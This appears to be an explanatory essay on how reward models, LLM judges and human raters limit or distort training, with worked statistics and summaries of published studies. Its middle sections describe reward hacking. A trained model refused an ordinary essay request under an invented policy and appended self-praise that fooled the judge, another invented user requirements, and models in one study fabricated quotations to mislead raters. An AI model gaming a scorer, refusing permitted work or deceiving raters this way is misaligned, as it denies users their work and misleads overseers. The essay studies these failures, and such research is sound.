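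The first experiment still suggests that these fairly small models had little knowledge of quality beyond what they could put into a translation of their own. For the circularity argument this is the bad case. Comparison with the model's own attempt can help a weaker generator catch up, but it can't guide one that is already ahead. (A model's preference for its own outputs raises further problems when it criticises its own work.)

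### How much quality a score can buy

A scorer is usually imperfect but right more often than chance. Its usefulness depends on how closely its scores track quality among the outputs it is given.

Take many outputs for the same input. Let S be the score and Q the true quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. An output with score s then has expected quality

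E[ Q | S = s ] = r · s

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 outputs therefore raises the expected quality by 2.5r. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of samples.

| Outputs sampled | Rise in score | Gain in quality, r = 0.8 | Gain in quality, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.46 |
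| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

A gain of 2.0 standard deviations means that the chosen output is better than about 98 per cent of what the generator produces. At a correlation of r = 0.3 the figure is 77 per cent, so even a poor scorer gives a real improvement. This counts against the strictest version of the circularity argument, because a scorer can improve a generator without being an expert, as long as its scores correlate positively with quality. TranslateGemma's developers chose from 128 candidates, which raises the score by about 2.6 standard deviations, so even a mediocre metric could have given them better training examples.

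The score, however, rises by 2.5 standard deviations in both columns, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell whether the scorer is good or bad. With r = 0.3, more than two thirds of that increase comes from errors that happened to raise the score.

The calculation also assumes that the correlation r is measured across different outputs for the same input. Published correlations usually pool many inputs, and a scorer can do well on pooled data by detecting which source texts are hard and so tend to be translated badly. This doesn't help it choose among 100 translations of one sentence.

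Improvement then lowers r. Suppose that training has removed the generator's worst habits, so that its outputs vary only half as much in quality as before, while the scorer's errors stay the same size. If u is the new spread of quality as a fraction of the old one, the correlation becomes

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

With u = 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 and one of 0.3 falls to 0.16. The gain from choosing the best of 100, in the original units, drops from 2.0 to 0.7 for the good scorer and from 0.75 to 0.19 for the poor one. This happens because the scorer's errors stay the same size while the differences it has to detect get smaller. Even in this favourable model, with well-behaved errors, each round of selection produces a smaller gain than the one before.

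### When the errors are rare but enormous

Normally distributed errors are benign because very large ones almost never occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when they do. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the scorer's error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are uncommon but not negligible.

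If an output has an extreme score, either its quality or the error must be unusually large. With thin tails on both sides, a moderately high value of each is the likeliest explanation, so a higher score still indicates better quality. With a heavy-tailed error, the likeliest explanation of an extreme score is one huge error, and the quality is then no better than average. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then

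E[ V | X + V ≥ t ] → E[ V ] as t → ∞

So a developer who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold t, and keeps raising t, ends up with outputs no better on average than unselected ones. But if the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, the same procedure makes expected quality grow without bound.

An invented example shows how selecting from more outputs can reduce quality. Suppose a scorer has r = 0.8 on ordinary outputs, but one output in 1,000 contains a pattern that earns it a large bonus. The bonuses vary so widely that the largest outweighs any difference in quality. Among 100 outputs, there is a 90 per cent chance that none has the pattern, and the average gain in quality is about 1.8. Among 10,000 outputs, several will almost certainly have it. The one with the largest bonus wins, and its expected quality is only average, so the whole gain is lost.

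The usual defence in reinforcement learning is the KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. The generator can be changed so that outputs scoring above some very high t appear a fraction c/t of the time, which adds roughly c to the average score. With c = 5 and t = 1,000, changing one output in 200 raises the average by about 5. As t grows, the change gets smaller and the penalty shrinks towards zero, because such outputs were never very rare in the heavy-tailed distribution. The generator can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty, without its outputs getting any better.

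The theorem proves that such generators exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would both grow, in which case quality could grow too. They also looked for heavy tails in two small reward models. When they ran one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, the scores looked roughly normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings also found little to exploit. Producing the best one 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, while increasing KL substantially. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophe in those two models, but thin-tailed scores only suggest thin-tailed errors, and both models are old and weak by present standards.

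Thin tails guarantee good results only if the error is also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this condition seems to fail in practice. It fails, for example, when the same feature of an output lowers its quality and raises its score, and reinforcement learning will then make that feature more common.

### An experiment with a stronger judge

The most detailed test of this is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Yale. It tests whether a judge that reasons before it scores is safer to train against than one that gives a score straight away. Measuring over-optimisation requires some measure of true quality, so the researchers used a stronger language model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge. All the results are therefore relative to that model's judgements, and this limitation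 turned out to matter more than anything else in the experiment.

The gold judge scored outputs for a broad mix of user requests on a scale of 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. Liu and colleagues used them to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for matching the gold score exactly, falling to 0 for the largest possible error.

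The judges then supplied the reward for three generators, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 requests that the judges had not seen. Liu and colleagues compared scores from the judge used in training with scores from the gold judge on 1,000 held-out requests.

Generators trained against non-reasoning judges showed classic over-optimisation. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. KL penalties of four different strengths did not prevent it either. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

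A developer could not have predicted this from the usual test of a judge, which measures how closely it agrees with the gold judge on ordinary outputs.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring criteria written by the gold judge | 0.90 | Over-optimisation again |
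| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Over-optimisation again |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge equally often but had opposite effects, and the second failed despite having the highest agreement of the five. Agreement on ordinary outputs is another form of the r in the selection arithmetic. This experiment confirms that it does little to predict agreement on the outputs a generator will produce when trained against the judge.

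Liu and colleagues read the outputs as well as the gold scores, which alone would have been good news for reasoning judges. One prompt was for at least 350 words on which habits to change in oneself to become successful. The trained Llama model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write text of any kind. It then printed a line to mark the end of its response, followed by a note that the refusal was correct and clearly explained, and an invented policy that banned essays of 350 words or any other length. The gold judge gave this output 9 out of 9, on the grounds that the refusal followed the policy and nothing looked adversarial.

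The model used this strategy consistently in more than 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected. The gold judge already had instructions to give very poor marks to anything crafted to get a high score. It still missed the strategy after the researchers added rules aimed at it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. In this experiment, GPT-4.1 judged responses on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing them with those of a baseline model. On the creative-writing requests, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6 per cent, while two far more capable models, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, scored 92.4 and 85.2. On the hard technical requests, the Llama model scored only 39.1.

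A version trained with a judge that compared two outputs at a time scored higher still, with 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on the hard requests, compared with 86.8 for o3 on the hard requests. Without the benchmark's correction for style, its creative-writing score was 99.2. This model added requirements to its response as if the user had asked for them, and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real and mark down the other response for not meeting them.

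Checking progress with a scorer not used in training failed as a safeguard twice here, once with the gold judge and once with GPT-4.1, and only human readers noticed. Different judges evidently share weaknesses that a generator can find by training against one of them. The effect was not universal, since the generators trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. Their results could also mean that a small judge that imitates this reasoning picks up the gold judge's blind spots, so a generator that learns to exploit the small judge also exploits the gold judge. Judges without access to the reasoning had blind spots too, but exploits that worked on them did not transfer to the gold judge. Under this explanation, the rising gold scores measured how well the exploits transferred.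 The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

The failure came from scoring errors tied to bad quality, since the outputs with the highest scores were useless to the user. Heavy tails can't explain it, because scores ran from 0 to 9, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. The judge also couldn't check the response's central claim, because it saw only the request and the response, and the policy appeared only in the response. A judge given the real policy would have had grounds to reject the refusal, which is one reason to give scorers more material.

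These are instruction-following models from 2024 and 2025, and a current judge might spot this particular refusal. Spotting it takes no literary skill, since anyone who wanted an essay could see that there wasn't one. So the experiment shows that a scorer can fail even where no expertise is needed, and that the scores it gives can then look like those of a frontier model. It isn't evidence that a scorer needs expert skill.

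### Captions and stories

Translation systems trained against MetricX show a milder form of the same behaviour. Deutsch and colleagues intend their argument to cover reference-free scorers for any task, including captioning, but they tested only translation and summarisation. The pattern was similar for summarisation. On one collection of news articles, summaries chosen to maximise a reference-free score were among the worst of the systems compared under a standard word-overlap metric.

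For captions, the argument rests on how the scorer works. Under CLIPScore, y*(x) is the string of words closest to the image in the scorer's mathematical space, and it need not be a sentence. For a photograph of two dogs on a beach, a list of accurate words such as "two dogs beach sand running dogs sea" might be at least as close as a good caption. The definition also doesn't favour the details a reader would want to know. CLIPScore lacks COMET-QE's advantage because its underlying model was trained on images paired with text, not on ratings of captions. Training on word-overlap scores has already produced disfluent captions, even though those scores used human references, so using a reference is not enough to prevent the problem.

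There is direct evidence that LLM judges give high scores to nonsense in fiction. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes an experiment that Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, published in August 2025, and a larger one he published the following March. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

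The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and with reasoning switched on. One highly rated passage began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and later mentioned whispering photons. Heilig noticed that after his first experiment the models began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", which he took as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught them to recognise those phrases. If so, the fix was narrow, because new nonsense still scored well.

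The judges' explanations suggest why. *What is Good?* (2026) analysed 30 pieces of reasoning in which a language model rated prose. Clear, accurate news writing got only 6 out of 10, while literary writing that took aesthetic risks got 9 or 10. The paper concludes that the model rewards signs of intentional choice more than the absence of mistakes. This preference is dangerous as a training reward, even though it is defensible as a theory of literature, because a generator can use strange diction as a sign of intention in text that has no substance.

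Heilig's work, which had not been peer-reviewed at the time of the report, tested judges but did not train a generator against them. It therefore shows that the judges make this error, but not how quickly a generator would learn to exploit it in training. He warns that companies increasingly use models to judge one another's work during development, so a preference like this could pass from one version to the next.

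Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agreed that the effect could bypass a model's judgement, but doubted that people are very different. His doubt is reasonable, since readers also sometimes mistake obscurity for depth. The report describes no human ratings of the same sentences, so we can't tell how much of the error is specific to language models and how much they learned from people.

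## Can human judgement train a system past human skill?

Human readers are fallible judges too, but developers get most of their information about the quality of open-ended outputs from people. People can't rate every output a generator produces in training, so developers collect a limited number of judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use reinforcement learning to train the generator to score well on that model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It could train a generator past human skill if people can reliably rank outputs that none of them could have produced.

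### From preferences to a score

Raters in RLHF usually compare two outputs instead of marking each one separately. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

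Suppose a reward model gives "Paul stood his sister up again" a score of 1.2 and "Paul once more failed to keep his appointment with his sister" a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives a probability of 0.69 that a rater will choose the first version. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.37 if the rater chooses the first version and 1.17 if the rater chooses the second. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the first version, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If 95 per cent prefer it, the difference is 2.94.

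The score therefore measures how widely raters agree that one output is better, not necessarily how much better it is. If 95 per cent of raters mark down a misplaced comma and 60 per cent prefer a better ending, the comma produces a score gap seven times as large as the ending does. A generator trained on such scores gains more from avoiding the comma than from improving the ending.

The formula also extends scores beyond the comparisons that people made. If 75 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, the score differences add up, and the formula predicts that 90 per cent would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. A generator could in principle improve in small steps until its outputs are far better than anything the raters could write. But the raters have to be able to recognise each improvement, and the formula has to hold for outputs unlike the ones they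 compared.

### Why many raters can be better than one

Even if no rater can recognise better work than they could produce, pooling their judgements can help, because a group can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose n raters vote on a pair, n is odd, and each is independently right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2

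where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. The table gives the results for two levels of individual accuracy.

| Raters | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Pooling raters' judgements makes the group reliable if each rater is slightly better than chance, but reliably wrong if each is slightly worse. The second case would apply when the worse of two translations is more fluent and most raters don't know the source language.

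Average accuracy can hide this problem. Raters might be right 70 per cent of the time on three quarters of the pairs, but only 30 per cent of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. Each rater would still be right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority vote of 25 raters would be right on about 74 per cent of pairs instead of 85. Adding more raters could never raise that above 75 per cent, because larger groups get the last quarter wrong more consistently.

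Developers often collect one or a few votes on each of many thousands of pairs, and rarely collect 25 on the same pair. The reward model combines these votes by learning what the preferred outputs have in common. Raters' mistakes tend to average out if they have nothing to do with the text. But if raters habitually choose the longer caption, the reward model can learn to favor length as easily as quality.

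Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LitBench* when they built a reward model for fiction from votes on Reddit, where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers only used pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. The more popular story was still longer in 65 per cent of pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict the winner, which left 43,827 for training. They also trained models on less filtered sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent without the correction for time, and at 70 per cent without the correction for length, in which case the model also strongly preferred the longer story. The extra data didn't help because it contained more of the same bias.

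Raters may also share a preference for outputs that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can bias a reward towards such outputs and make the trained model more likely to agree uncritically. A writing assistant trained this way might praise a weak draft or fail to point out its faults.

Voting also discards knowledge held by a minority. If one rater in 25 knows that a phrase is a legal term and the other 24 prefer a looser translation, the vote picks the wrong one. Asking raters to mark specific errors preserves what that one person knows. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* (2025) describes a method from Google researchers in which a second rater reviews existing error marks and adds, corrects or deletes some of them. If each rater independently found 60 per cent of the errors, two passes would find 84 per cent. The existing marks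 can also come from a machine.

### How much the rater's skill matters

The best-known evidence on translation is *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a 2021 study by Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google. Professional translators, who could see the whole document, marked errors in the output of leading systems from a 2020 competition. They ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers who had already rated them, and clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

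A developer who had trained on the crowd's ratings would have optimised for a different target, one that gave less weight to the remaining faults of machine translation. Pooling would not have fixed this, since the crowd's ratings were already averages over many judgements. The systems are old, but the problem probably gets worse as systems improve, because only a careful specialist notices the errors that remain. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, from 2025, likewise concludes that better protocols are not enough without high-quality annotations from skilled linguists.

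Expertise is harder to define in fiction. Fein and colleagues treated Reddit's readers as the authority and tested whether a scorer could predict which of two human-written stories those readers preferred. The best LLM judge they tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right on 73 per cent of 2,480 pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the filtered votes, reached 78 per cent. Training a model to write out its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent. The LLM judges they tested are now old, and newer ones may have closed the gap, but the result shows that a small model can learn a large group's taste from comparisons alone.

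Some of that taste looks like literary judgement and some like the habits of one forum. Readers tended to favour stories with detailed inner thoughts and stories that comment on themselves as stories. They tended to mark down long passages of world-building and sustained first-person narration, though many good novels are written in the first person throughout.

The reward model did much worse on stories written by language models. Fein and colleagues used it to rank stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare its top-ranked story with its bottom-ranked one for each of 40 prompts. The workers chose the top-ranked story 56.4 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance even though the two stories were at opposite ends of the ranking. The reward model may not have learned to judge machine-written fiction, or the workers may have disagreed among themselves.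 Either would make the reward model a weak signal for training.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model partly on edits that professional writers made to AI-written drafts. Each edited passage is assumed to be better than the original, which gives the model a comparison to learn from. These labels draw on more expertise than upvotes do, because an editor has to find the fault and write something better. But the method still depends on people who already have the skill, since the comparisons only cover the distance between an AI draft and an editor's version of it. To train a generator past the editors' standard, the reward model would have to extrapolate beyond those comparisons.

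Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on the data that Chakrabarty's group released. It was right 48 per cent of the time on one set of 1,210 comparisons and 47 per cent on another of 144, which is no better than chance. On a third set of 301 it reached 67 per cent. The model learned from the preferences of Reddit readers, and the low scores may mean that professional editors value different things. But it may also have failed because the texts were unfamiliar, since it was trained on whole human-written stories and the test data were mostly edited machine drafts. Either way, a reward model that has learned one group's preferences can't be assumed to measure good writing in general.

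None of these studies used captions, which pose a different difficulty when they are long. A detailed caption of a street market might make 30 claims. If three are false and a rater catches each one 80 per cent of the time, the rater will miss at least one in about half of these captions. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the caption prompts the rater to look for what it leaves out. Comparing two captions helps if one mentions a child under a stall that the other leaves out, since the rater can then look for the child. If neither caption mentions the child, the generator can't learn about that omission from the rater's choice.

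### Can training make the raters worse?

The pooling calculation treats a rater's accuracy as fixed, but a generator trained on human approval might learn to produce errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

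The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to human evaluations of such arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI responses. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers spent up to three minutes evaluating each answer, and 10 students spent up to ten minutes evaluating each program. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly improved.

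| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, training pushed the raters' accuracy below chance, where taking a majority vote lowers it further. If each of 25 independent raters were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on every question, the majority would be right only about one time in five.

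The raters' comments suggested how this happened. The trained model invented quotations and statistics that sounded authoritative, and it argued for wrong answers more consistently than before. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on actual correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people much less often.

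*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later replication attempt by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the cause of the result. They examined the code and found that during training the model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story, while the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened stories. The reward models received none of the story. Because the generator could not find the right answer and the scorer could not recognise it, training could reward only persuasion. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model picked the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

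Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-preferences experiment with a newer Llama model, reasoning before the answer, and full stories for both the generator and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50. To separate the causes, they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. Most of the generator's improvement therefore came from access to the full story.

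They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions had been cut short, but didn't retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document, and that many companies also cut their inputs short.

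The replication removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The finding that people too often accepted the particular outputs they judged still stands. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to using this experiment to measure how strong that incentive is in practice.

The comparison bears on the circularity because the scorer needed only more information and did not first have to become a better reader, a point neither group emphasises. Once a reward model fitted to general human preferences had the evidence, it led the generator towards correct answers. But Wen's reply also has force, because a rater who judges one chapter of a translated novel may not know that a pun in it depends on chapter two. The rerun also used questions with right answers, so it is weak evidence on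 whether the same remedy works for style.

### When the metrics match the raters

Researchers also use human labels to rank automatic metrics by how well they agree with people. This works as long as the people are clearly better judges than the metrics.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested that assumption by ranking human annotators alongside the metrics. They scored each annotator and metric by agreement with a separate set of human annotations. The best metrics often ranked level with the annotators or higher. The researchers urge caution about calling this human parity and ask whether anyone can still reliably measure improvements in translation evaluation.

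A simple model shows why the measurement breaks down. Suppose that a rater's score is the sum of true quality, a bias common to all raters, and noise peculiar to that rater. Let these be independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Three scorers would then have the following correlations with the rater:

| Scorer | What it measures | Correlation with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect metric | Quality only | 0.71 |
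| Second rater | Quality, the same bias, different noise | 0.75 |
| Metric fitted to human ratings | Quality and the same bias, no noise | 0.87 |

The perfect metric comes last because it loses points wherever the raters make the same mistake, while the metric that reproduces their bias gains points there. A metric can therefore rank above human annotators either because it judges better than they do or only because it better predicts what other annotators will write, and agreement with those annotators can't distinguish the two.

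This limits what developers can learn from human labels about a scorer meant for superhuman training. If a scorer judged quality more accurately than the raters, the standard test could rank it below an ordinary one. More skilled raters reduce the shared bias and make the test more informative, which is one reason to use professionals. Developers can also settle disagreements between the raters and the scorer by checking evidence, such as a dictionary or the author's notes, instead of treating the rating as correct.

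### How far a few human labels can go

Professional labels are expensive, so a developer might use an LLM judge to score thousands of outputs cheaply and have people label only a few hundred of them. The developer then uses the labelled outputs to estimate how far the judge's average is off, and corrects it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no method of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

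The simplest case has outputs that are either acceptable or not, and unlimited free verdicts from the judge. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The best correction multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 − ρ². Now suppose that a fraction p of the model's outputs are acceptable, with p above one half, and that the judge's verdicts are right more than half the time but no more often than p. The largest possible value of ρ² is then

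ρ² = 1 − 1/(2p)

which is never more than one half. With p = 0.9, a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 labels still needs at least 556. The saving is small because the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model does, so a verdict of "unacceptable" may well be the judge's error. A judge that was right 95 per cent of the time could bring the number down to 370 at best. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than the theorem allows.

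The circularity argument is about this condition, in which a generator has caught up with its judge. Developers then most need human labels to check whether training still works, and the judge is least able to replace those labels. Suppose one version of a translator produces acceptable output 90 per cent of the time and the next version 91 per cent. People would have to label about 6,900 independent outputs from each version for the difference to equal two standard errors. A judge no more accurate than the translators could reduce that number to about 3,800.

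The theorem concerns measuring a model's average quality, so it doesn't rule out that a scorer fitted to a few labels could be useful in training. It also assumes the labels are correct. If the raters share a bias, the correction moves the judge's average towards that bias, and the developer gets a precise estimate of what the raters think.

### What limits the raters

Outputs from one well-trained generator tend to be close in quality, which makes raters less reliable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 general questions. They showed each pair in both orders, to different students. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the two verdicts conflicted on 14.5 per cent of pairs. When all the answers came from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as they would in training,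 the verdicts conflicted on 33.2 per cent, even though the students spent 10.4 minutes on each comparison instead of 7.3.

If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, these conflict rates correspond to raters who are right 92 and 79 per cent of the time. The second figure is still well above chance, so pooling votes would work. But the number of votes needed grows quickly as accuracy falls towards 50 per cent. To get a majority that is right 85 per cent of the time, we would need 25 raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, about 105 at 55 per cent, or about 2,700 at 51 per cent. At 51 per cent, a shared bias that lowers each rater's accuracy by two percentage points would make the majority wrong more often than right.

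Human labels can therefore train a system past human skill if the raters have the evidence they need to judge which output is better, are right more often than wrong about the generator's current outputs, and don't all make the same mistakes. No one needs to be able to write the better output. The raters do need to keep labelling new outputs as the generator improves, because their accuracy on older outputs is a poor predictor of their accuracy on newer ones.

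When only specialists can tell which output is better, the circularity moves to the raters, who must already have specialist skill. This already seems normal for translation, since crowd workers and professionals ranked systems differently in 2020. Training can then improve a system only until the specialists together can no longer detect further improvement, a point that may be above the best work any of them has produced. A taste that all the raters share sets a different limit, because adding raters reproduces that taste more exactly instead of correcting it.

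## Do reference answers break the circularity or cap the result?

Specialists can also give a scorer some of their skill by writing a good answer before training starts. The scorer sees this reference answer, but the generator doesn't see it while writing. A judge who knows no Greek can't tell that "Cry me a river" mistranslates the idiom about Charalambos, but given the human version, "It was a complete disaster", can at least see that the two differ in tone. The contributor did the hard work of understanding the idiom once, and a scorer can reuse that work on every output the generator produces.

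People can sometimes write a useful reference without having the target skill. Someone who was at a party can write a clumsy caption that correctly names the people in a photograph, and a scorer can use it to catch a fluent caption that gets the names wrong. This breaks the circularity for the accuracy of the names, because the information comes from having been at the party. A reference for an idiom or a pun usually needs a skilled author, so training still depends on someone who already has the skill.

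### How much a correct reference helps a judge

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured what a reference adds to a judge's own knowledge. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. For the finance questions, the annotators were the same professionals.

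Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, they had to pick the correct one of two responses. Each judge had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the human experts, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
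|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer, as premise 3 predicts. A human reference fixed most of this problem. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, the reference raised its agreement from 0.16 to 0.81 when it graded one response at a time. A judge can therefore grade answers it couldn't have produced, as long as someone else can write the reference.

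The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement across the five judges averaged 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with the human answer. References that people had deliberately made wrong lowered it to 0.21, because judges then rejected correct responses. References can also be wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

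Developers could get correct references with less work by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. But this works only for questions that some model can already answer. For other questions, a person has to write the answer, or at least know enough to correct a wrong one.

References can also reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can't cut that number by more than half if it is no more accurate than the model it grades. A reference can make the judge more accurate than the model, so the limit no longer applies. Researchers can then use the professionals' 160 hours of work to grade any number of later models.

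However, these questions have unambiguous answers. One asks for a company's lease expense, which is $7,875, and no response can improve on that figure. A translation can be better than its reference, and this experiment doesn't show how a judge would score one that is.

### Why a reference can become a ceiling

If the score is similarity to a reference, nothing can score higher than the reference itself. Writing s(y, y_ref) for the similarity between an output y and the reference,

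s(y, y_ref) ≤ s(y_ref, y_ref)

A translation that improves on the reference must differ from it, so it loses points. Deutsch and colleagues made the same objection to reference-free scorers, whose preferred output acts as a hidden reference. With a human reference, the result is at least capped by the quality of a person's work rather than by a metric's mistakes.

An LLM judge can avoid this limit if its instructions allow it to rate an output above the reference. But the reference is then little help, because it shows what good work looks like but not which differences from it are improvements. To rank two translations that are both better than the reference, the judge has to rely on its own skill.

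Adversarial training has a different kind of ceiling. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, in which one network, the discriminator, learns to tell human examples from those made by another, the generator. The generator learns to make examples that the discriminator classifies as human. Its output doesn't have to match any particular reference, so it seems free to write something new, as long as the result looks human.

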